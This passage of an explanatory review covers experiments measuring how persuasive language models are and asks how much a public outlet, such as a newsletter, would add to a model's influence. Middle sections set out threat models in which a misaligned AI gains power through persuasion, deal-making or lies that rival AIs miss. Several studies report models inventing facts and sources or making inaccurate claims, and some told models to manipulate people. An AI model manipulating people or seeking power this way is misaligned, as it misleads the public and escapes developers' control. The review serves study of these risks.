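# How persuasive language models are, and what a public platform would add to their influence

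## How persuasion is measured, and why a public channel is in question

Large language models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that learn from large amounts of text and reply to what people type. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure how much these models can change people's opinions, first comparing them with ordinary people and more recently with expert persuaders. Most of these experiments study private conversations between one person and one model. A related question is how much influence a model would gain if it could also address the public.

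The question matters in practice because some people want to give AI systems a public outlet, either as a courtesy or as part of a bargain. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has done so as a courtesy. In an interview before its retirement in January 2026, the model Claude Opus 3 expressed a wish to go on sharing its "musings", and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced a newsletter of weekly essays, to run for at least three months, which staff would review and post but not edit. The bargain would be with misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from those their developers and users intend. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy such a system's undemanding preferences, as long as they do not catch it acting dangerously, so that it has less to gain from undermining them.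 It mentions "a continued voice via a blog" as one possible preference. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that payment might induce a misaligned system to reveal its misalignment, which developers badly need to know about. It remains open whether models want anything at all, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out. Even if they do, Redwood Research's proposal excludes preferences that would help the system towards long-term power if satisfied. That rules out a blog that could swing the opinions of millions, though not one that hardly anyone reads, so the wisdom of offering a blog depends on how much influence it would have.

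A public channel here means an outlet through which a model addresses many people at once under its own name, such as a newspaper column, a newsletter or a social media account. Claude Opus 3's newsletter qualifies even though employees publish the posts. A speech that a politician drafts with a chatbot does not, because the politician gives it under their own name, and neither does a network of fake accounts that pose as human. The models in question already talk with many users in private, so the question is how much a public channel would add to the influence they have through those conversations.

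### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as that the government should lower the voting age, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treated group or a control group. The treated group reads a persuasive text or talks with a persuader. The control group reads or talks about something unrelated or, in some studies, does nothing. Everyone then rates the same statement again. The persuasive effect is the average change in the treated group's ratings minus the average change in the control group's.

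Here is an invented example:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| Control | 40 | 41 | +1 |

The persuasive effect is 14 − 1 = 13 points.

The subtraction matters because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Some reconsider, some clicked carelessly the first time, and some started thinking because of the question itself. The control group moved by one point without hearing any argument, so one of the treated group's 14 points was probably not due to the argument.

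Random assignment makes the control group a fair comparison. With enough people, chance makes the two groups nearly alike in age, politics, stubbornness and all other traits, including those nobody recorded. If participants chose their own group, the people who signed up to argue with a chatbot might be more open to changing their minds, and some of the difference between the groups would come from that openness rather than from the chatbot.

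In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this plan to compare AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Each participant rated one of ten British policy positions by answering three questions, and the researchers averaged the answers to reduce noise. Software then matched each participant, on arrival, with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Conversations could run to ten exchanges, and participants could leave after the second.

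Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Friendly chat may put people in an agreeable mood, and the effect of that mood would count as persuasion if the control group did nothing. Because the control group also chats, subtracting its result removes the effect.

Researchers usually estimate the persuasive effect with a statistical model rather than by subtracting averages. The model predicts each person's final rating from their first rating and their group, and the term for the group gives the persuasive effect. The first rating is usually the best predictor of the final one, so including it removes much of the noise. Hackenburg and colleagues also include the policy issue and the number of conversations the person has already had, and they allow for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to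 persuade. This is necessary because many of their participants took part several times, and five conversations with one person provide less information than five conversations with five people.

Some published figures compare two persuaders. Suppose a second persuader in the invented experiment moves people from 40 to 50. Its effect is 10 − 1 = 9 points, so the first persuader has an advantage of 13 − 9 = 4 points. That 4 is the difference between two sizeable effects, though a reader who sees only that figure might mistake it for a single weak effect.

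People who quit partway through an experiment can bias its result. If those who dislike being argued with leave the treated group, the people who remain will look more persuadable than the group originally assigned at random. Researchers therefore report how many people left each group, and some, including Hackenburg and colleagues, recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing ratings.

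### Points, standard deviations and uncertainty

Published studies use "percentage point" for two different things. One is a point on the agreement scale, as in the example above, and the term for it here is a scale point. The other is a percentage of people, usually those who change sides, meaning that they start below the midpoint of 50 and finish above it. Neither figure can stand in for the other. Take a group of 100 people whose average rises from 40 to 54, and consider how that might come about:

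- Everyone starts at 40 and moves to 54. All 100 people have changed sides.
- Everyone starts at 40, 28 people jump to 90, and the other 72 do not move. The share who changed sides is 28%.
- Half start at 10 and half at 70, and everyone moves up by 14. Nobody has changed sides.

The average movement is 14 scale points in each case. Shares can also mislead, because a researcher may calculate them among all participants or only among those who opposed the statement at the start. The second method gives a larger figure for the same conversations because it excludes people who already agreed and so could not be converted.

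Other studies use a scale from 1 to 7, or combine answers to several questions, which makes effects measured in points hard to compare across studies. Researchers usually deal with this by dividing the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's ratings are. When ratings form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average. If the SD in the invented experiment is 26 points, an effect of 13 points is 0.5 SD. An effect of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.6 is also 0.5 SD, so the two effects are the same size relative to how much people already disagreed. But on a polarized issue, where ratings cluster at both ends of the scale and the SD is large, the same change in points is a smaller effect when measured in SDs.

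Any such estimate also depends on which people happened to land in which group. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated in such a way that, if they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. Say the invented experiment has 600 people in each group, and the final ratings have an SD of 26. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance throws the estimate off, is

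√(26²/600 + 26²/600) ≈ 1.5 points.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 10 to about 16. With 150 people in each group, the standard error doubles and the interval runs from about 7 to 19. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but that is weaker than evidence of no effect, especially in a small study. The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the participants are unrepresentative, recruiting more people like them narrows the interval without making the result any more relevant to everyone else.

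Chance can also mislead when researchers have many results to choose from. A study may include several outcomes, a dozen issues and any number of subgroups. If a model has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, on average one will appear to show an effect. Preregistration discourages researchers from singling out that result, though it doesn't help if they are asking the wrong question. Before collecting data, they publish their hypotheses, main outcome, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis, so readers can later check the paper against the plan. An analysis outside the plan may still be sound, but it deserves more caution. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments, but not the survey they sent participants some months later.

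### What counts as persuasion

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) draws on a long tradition in psychology to describe persuasion as communication intended to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behavior without coercion, typically through language. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about the details. Roughly, persuasion appeals to a person's judgment, while manipulation gets around it by lying, by hiding who is speaking and why, or by playing on fear or loneliness.

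The standard experiment cannot distinguish a participant who moves 13 points because of a good argument from one who moves 13 points because of an invented statistic. Researchers have to examine the messages to tell them apart, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran every persuader's messages through an automated system that extracts factual claims and checks them against the web. It is also hard to write instructions that ask a model to be persuasive without making it manipulative. Marusich and colleagues asked a model for explanations at several levels of persuasiveness, and they acknowledge that the most persuasive set also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

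The word "intentionally" can be hard to apply to chatbots, because a model may shift someone's opinion while answering an ordinary question, without anyone intending to persuade. The broader term "influence" covers those cases too.

Experiments also differ in whether participants can reply to the persuader. In some, everyone in a condition reads the same written message. In others, each participant has a dialogue, meaning a text conversation with the persuader. The persuader in a dialogue can respond to the participant's doubts, which the writer of a message can only guess at. Dialogues also take longer, so they deliver more material. Because each dialogue is different, these experiments measure the effect of a model working under certain instructions, whereas written-message experiments measure the effect of a particular text. A social media account that answers its followers falls between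 the two formats, but a newsletter is a series of written messages. An effect measured in a fifteen-minute dialogue therefore should not be assumed to apply to a column.

What people say on a scale can also differ from what they do. Moving a slider has no consequences for participants, and those who have just heard twenty minutes of argument for one side can guess which answer the researchers hope for and may give it out of politeness. Comparing them with a control group does little to correct for this, because the control group has heard no argument and doesn't feel the same pressure. One response is to measure something that costs participants money. In one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They report the outcome as a percentage of the bonus, so one point is a penny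 per person. Donating is real behavior, but it is very different from voting or setting up a monthly direct debit.

Marusich and colleagues studied decisions instead. Their 320 participants saw a description of a person and an AI prediction, in most conditions with an explanation, and judged, for example, whether a student would pass a course. These questions have right answers, so the researchers could record both whether people followed the AI and whether they were right to do so. Researchers can rarely check the second for questions about policy. An experiment can show that opinions on the voting age changed, but not whether they changed for the better.

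Most ratings also don't show whether an opinion lasts, because participants give them minutes after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again weeks or months later, and many will not answer.

### What paid participants can and cannot show

Both studies recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour. Participants like these are well suited to comparisons. If people from the same pool are randomly assigned to one of two models arguing for the same position, a difference in effect comes from the models, because whatever is peculiar about people who fill in surveys for money applies to both groups.

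The size of an effect generalizes less well than the ranking. Participants have agreed to take part, and they are paid, which gives them a reason to read to the end. Researchers commonly exclude those who do not engage. A panel can match the national population on age, sex and region but include nobody who would refuse to discuss immigration with a stranger online. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such people may respond differently. The persuader and participant are also strangers, whereas the author of a weekly newsletter may become familiar to its readers, and it is unclear whether that would build trust or bore them. Outside the experiment, people also hear opposing arguments.

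The largest omission is exposure, meaning how many people see a message and how often. In the standard experiment, researchers show the message to everyone in the treated group, usually once, whereas a newsletter's publisher has to attract readers. If a text that moves paid participants by 13 points reached one adult in a hundred, and moved those readers just as much, average opinion in the country would shift by 0.13 points. The experiment measures the 13-point effect but not how many people the text would reach outside it, and researchers disagree about what mainly limits a model's influence.

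## Three views of what limits a model's influence

Some researchers and commentators think that audiences are easy to find and persuasive skill is rare, so giving a very skilled model an audience would be dangerous. Others think that attention is scarce and that even a brilliant persuader achieves little without an audience. A third possibility is that chatbots already reach so many people in private that a public channel would make little difference.

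### The case that skill is scarce

Few people can reliably change a stranger's mind, though anyone can start a newsletter or open a social media account. If that shortage of skill is what stops any one speaker from swaying whole populations, AI may remove that limit. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) pairs this post with one from October 2026, in which Elon Musk predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would win over many people, perhaps including himself. Neither post gives a reason. Altman's forecast has since gained some support from the contest in which AI systems moved opinions further than expert debaters and canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the contest, wrote that the question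 is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a reason to expect superhuman persuasion that doesn't rely on trickery. The easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A persuader who wants something in return therefore looks for actions that benefit both sides. Two people may have few such deals to make, but a persuader who knows what many people want can arrange deals among them and take a share of the gains, much as a market maker in finance profits by buying from one person and selling to another. The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people, since 100 people form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500.

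Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate. The Senate assigned committee seats largely by seniority, so many senators held seats that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable, persuaded senators to swap, and gained influence over the people he had helped. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, so charm does not explain his power. An AI could keep track of far more people and search far more possible trades than Johnson could, and it could often solve people's problems directly. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and that for a sufficiently intelligent AI this bound is probably well above human ability.

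Honest persuasion can still be dangerous. Each person may gain from their own deal with an AI while wishing the AI had less power. Anyone who refuses loses the full benefit of their deal but barely slows the AI down, because everyone else can still accept. Competition between AIs might reduce the share each one takes, but Binder thinks small advantages could compound until one AI took most of the gains. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, adds that rival AIs may be unable to catch each other's lies. It also argues that a powerful misaligned AI could influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person directly, and that the person might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried.

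Binder's argument is theoretical. Johnson's method did not depend on a public platform. He dealt with senators individually and learned what each one wanted, which a newsletter writer cannot do unless readers write back. If Binder is right, private conversations would be the better tool for an AI seeking power, and a public channel would help mainly by bringing people into those conversations.

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, takes the possibility of dangerously persuasive models seriously enough to test for it. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which sets out the abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the April 2026 version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings,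 to a degree that makes severe harm more likely. Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the research behind Google's tests, which consisted of nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Researchers told models to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements, then measured whether people's beliefs and choices changed. The models were least successful on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another, which is evidence against treating persuasive skill as a single quantity. King also counts rational persuasion as beneficial, so an AI that gained power in Binder's way, through honest deals that people welcomed, might never reach Google's threshold.

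### The case that attention is scarce

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. Simon expects the influence of these systems to stay limited for the foreseeable future, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

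Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That is a saving of between a quarter and about a half. Simon's essay presents the estimate as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become, but a chatbot's replies cost very little to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on finding people who will listen.

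Tadepalli looks for AI persuasion outside experiments and finds hardly any. Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns also had AI chatbots exchange text messages with voters, which is closer to what the experiments test. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

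Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source and may not hold their beliefs very strongly.

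The reply rate is the best of this evidence because it directly measures the supposed bottleneck, though it comes from a single campaign. The election result is much weaker, because the effect of ads can't be separated from everything else that moved voters in one election, and using AI to produce an ad is quite different from letting a model argue with a voter. The influence operations are a biased sample, since the public record contains only the detected ones, but they do show that access to a capable model is not enough to attract an audience.

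Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, tries to weigh the experiments against this record. Linch sets out four levels of persuasive ability:

- the median person
- the median professional at their own work, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating
- the best humans in each field
- ability meaningfully beyond that of any human

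Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness. The experiments alone would suggest a higher ranking, and they may even understate what models can do, because ethical and practical limits keep researchers from testing a model's full ability. But the experimental settings are contrived, and Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world.

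This low placement depends partly on Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing new ideologies, as well as winning arguments. A model that won every debate but could not attract a listener would do badly by that definition and very well in the experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "persuasion", but there is also a factual question of whether models can learn to attract attention as well as they have learned to argue. If they can, the bottleneck is temporary.

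For anyone deciding whether to offer a model a public channel, it matters where the audience comes from. A column in a widely read newspaper, unlike a new newsletter, comes with readers, so it would give a model the audience that Simon and Tadepalli think it lacks.

### The case that private conversations already matter more

A chatbot already has its users' attention. They ask it questions and read the answers, often many times a week. If those answers shape opinions, a column by the same model might add only a modest number of readers to a much larger number of users, and many of those readers would already be users.

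This view has fewer declared supporters. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "AI persuades by flooding you, not by understanding you", comes closest to stating it. It warns that AI could become people's single entry point for search, shopping and political information. Even if each conversation had a small effect, their number and frequency would then give the platform enormous power. It adds that similar fears about every new communication technology have usually been exaggerated. The commentary does not compare conversations with a public channel, so the conclusion that a column would add little is an inference from its argument.

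Huxiu also reports that, of 8,000 people, only 73 were willing to talk about politics with an AI. This seems to count against the view, but the figure is more relevant to conversations set up to persuade people than to ordinary use. Someone who declines an invitation to debate may still ask a chatbot what a new tax would cost them.

Three other sources support parts of the case, but none argues that a public channel would add little. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing,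 because they thought an AI's position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion. Tomaino's underlying concern is whether people could adopt AI's biases through conversation. Simon reports that conversations in a large British study were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. According to King, Google's manipulation threshold concerns "direct human-AI interactions", which suggests that Google looks for the danger there.

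There are reasons to doubt that it would. A columnist chooses the subject every week, whereas in an ordinary conversation the user chooses it, and most people seldom ask about voting or the regulation of AI. A public channel can also create common knowledge, which is what people know and know that others know. Linch counts this as a form of persuasion. If a million people each hear a claim in private, each may believe that no one else has heard it, but readers of a famous column can assume that others have read it too.

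### How developers classify persuasion

Developers disagree about whether persuasive skill is among the most serious dangers of AI. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Google's framework, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion about eighteen months after Altman's forecast. It also left persuasion off a secondary list of abilities that OpenAI thinks need more research.

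OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Existing tools must not already be able to cause it, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI states that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not specify which ones it fails. It may well fail the last one, since opinions usually change slowly and opponents have time to reply.

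The company still addresses persuasion in other ways. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists measures including rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. These measures mostly concern what customers do with a model. OpenAI also believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards that show where online content came from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now regard persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it releases a model whose abilities cross a threshold, but no degree of persuasive skill now triggers that requirement.

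Google and OpenAI may disagree less about the facts than about what standard a risk must meet. For models that reach its manipulation threshold, Google recommends the lowest level of protection against theft that it applies to any critical threshold. It reasons that the harm would arrive relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. By similar reasoning, persuasion would fail OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. Google still tests for harmful manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to OpenAI's models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025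 version.

### The points in dispute

The choice between these views turns on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

- How much better are models than skilled humans at persuasion? A large advantage across many settings would make any audience more dangerous. An advantage that came only from writing more, faster, would matter less in a column, where human authors can take their time.
- Does personalization help? Binder's argument relies on knowing what each person wants, but Simon reports that fitting answers to people's attitudes and demographics did little in the British study. If personalization does help, it favors private conversations, because every reader of a column gets the same text.
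- Do the results hold outside paid studies? Tadepalli and Linch doubt it, mainly because they see so few effects in the world. Small effects spread over many people would be hard to see, however, even if they were real.
- How do people respond to an author who is openly an AI? They might discount what it writes, or they might resist less, as Tomaino's participants did in conversation.
- How many people would a public channel reach who do not already talk with the model, and how often would they read it?

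## Models compared with ordinary people and campaign advertising

Researchers first compared language models with members of the public, and later with campaign advertising. The models in the oldest experiments are long out of date, but those experiments used written messages, the format closest to a newspaper column.

### Written messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. In the first, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favor of banning smoking in public places. People on Prolific did the same task, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. Participants then read a message by the model, a message by a person, or an unrelated text on a subject such as the history of skiing. The second experiment used the same design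 for a ban on assault weapons.

The model's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 scale points, and the people's messages by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the model's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the people's by 2.4. In both experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between model and people includes zero, and a gap of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. A third experiment, with no human writers, covered four other policies such as a carbon tax, and the model's messages had an effect of 3.2 points.

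Some participants read a message that another person had picked as the best of five written by the model. In the smoking experiment, these messages had an effect of 5.0 points, compared with 3.6 for messages that nobody had picked. Across both experiments, the gain from picking was 0.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 1.88). If the gain is real, a model would be somewhat more persuasive in a newspaper whose editor chose among the model's drafts than in a newsletter that published all of them.

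In the second experiment, Bai and colleagues asked participants who had probably written the message they read. About 94% of those who had read a message by the model named some kind of human author, so the experiment can't show how persuasive the same messages would be if readers were told an AI wrote them.

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, with 3,832 participants. They chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. People and several Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it.

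Within each class of Claude model, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. The most persuasive was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic later gave a newsletter. It scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most readers either kept their rating the same or raised it by one point.

Durmus and colleagues showed their control group arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, instead of the usual unrelated text, and found that hardly anyone changed their minds. This control does not measure how much ratings of a debatable claim drift when people answer twice, so some of the measured change may not be persuasion. The comparison between Claude and the human writers is more reliable, because any drift would affect both.

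The models wrote under four instructions, and the most persuasive arguments came from the one that let them invent facts and sources. A newspaper that checked its columnists' facts would remove that advantage. The human writers had a chance of a bonus but were amateurs, as in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, so matching them is a low standard for a newspaper columnist.

### A model against paid persuaders

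In dialogues, models began to persuade better than people. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

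Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Neither percentage is a persuasive effect, because many people would have given that answer anyway. The people who took the quiz alone provide the missing baseline:

| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
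| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |

Claude's effect was about one and a half times that of the human persuaders when it argued for correct answers and almost twice theirs when it argued for wrong ones. The gap may be wider for wrong answers because 70% of answers were already correct, so a persuader could raise the score by at most 30 points but lower it by up to 70.

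Some of Claude's lead probably came from how much it wrote. It wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders, who typed in real time and could not use the web, wrote about 14. Claude also used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words tended to win more often. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the wording. A human columnist has days to write and can look things up, so a lead based on speed and volume would be smaller against a columnist.

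Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, which would leave about four points by the tenth, while the human persuaders held steady. Liu and colleagues found that when quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they then followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. After the same experience with human persuaders, they kept following them about as often as before. Half of the advice was wrong by design, far more than most readers would tolerate from a columnist, but the result still suggests that a model that repeatedly misleads the same audience will lose some of its influence.

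Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and the overall lead nearly disappeared. People followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek did persuade people more often than humans did, 34.7% of the time against 28.2%. This comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

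### Chatbots arguing for candidates

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade people about election candidates, a harder subject than quiz questions, which rarely touch people's loyalties. Nature published their paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates in a real election: Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The American conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are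 Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025).

The chatbots had most effect on people who had opposed their candidate at the start. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the size of the movement on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Election | Participants | Movement among opponents (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
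| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 |

News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports figures for voting intentions from the study's senior author, David Rand. About one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed their intention, as did one in 25 in the United States. These are shares of people, while the figures in the table are scale points.

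Americans may have moved less because they had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. Another of Lin's experiments supports this explanation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about 500 people in Massachusetts talked with a chatbot about a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, and their opinions shifted by more than ten points. Few of them are likely to have had a long-standing view on psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* adds that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. A columnist who wanted to change opinions would probably do better with an obscure ballot measure than with a presidential race.

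About a third of the effect remained when the researchers contacted the American participants a month later. Chatbots that discussed policy were more persuasive than those that discussed personality, and the effect fell sharply when the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one.

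Lin's study had no human persuaders, so its main comparison is with advertising. Waldron describes the 3.9-point movement towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of ads that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, which puts the average ad at about one point. The other American chatbot, which argued for Trump, had about one and a half times the effect of an average ad. On policy questions, professionally made video ads move viewers by about 4.5 points, according to the website Brewminate, while the chatbots in Massachusetts moved people by 10 to 14 points, two to three times as much.

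### Advertising and chatbots in the same experiment

These ratios compare results from different experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the ads had different viewers in different settings, so the ads' effects may not carry over. Their study, at Yale University, includes a direct comparison.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to watch a video ad of 30 to 60 seconds, talk with a chatbot, or watch a video unrelated to politics. In the ad, a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. The chatbot argued for the same policy and ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. Compared with the unrelated video, the ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The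 chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and all four models raised it more than the ad did.

These figures are shares of people, so someone who moved from neutral to mild support counts as much as someone who moved from strong opposition to support. The chatbots' effect was one and a half times that of the ad, compared with four times in Lin's study. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots or the ad.

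The same survey was meant to include an ad against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault left viewers with a blank page. The chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points on this issue. Chen and colleagues compared that with an ad from an earlier study, which had moved 9.7% of its viewers. They then adjusted the ad's figure to 5.9% to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment roughly doubles the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7, although the groups differed only slightly on the recorded traits. The result for tuition needs no such adjustment, so it deserves more weight.

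A chatbot also gets more time than an ad. In a typical conversation it wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read. The experiment shows which of the two persuades a person more if they sit through it, which is useful to a campaign, but it doesn't isolate skill in arguing or account for the difficulty of getting people to take part. On the tuition figures, a campaign would need two people to talk with the chatbot for every three who watched the ad to match the ad's total effect. The low reply rate that Tadepalli reports suggests that this would be hard.

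Chen and colleagues ran another experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and newer models. This time each chatbot argued against whatever view the participant already held on one of the two policies, and no one saw an ad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The 6.9-point gap between the most and least persuasive of these models is as wide as the gap between the average chatbot and the ad in the August experiment.

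Even that ranking depended on the instructions. Half of the chatbots received a plain request to persuade, and the other half received instructions to persuade by providing information. The informational instructions raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, so GPT-5 ranked ahead of Claude only under the plain request.

### Why the average across studies is close to zero

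Models matched amateur writers, beat paid persuaders in a quiz and beat a campaign ad. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, Scientific Reports, December 2025) found no difference in persuasiveness, on average, between models and humans. It combines into one estimate the results of seven papers, chosen from 112 screened, with experiments that directly compared the two. Together, the seven papers cover 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons.

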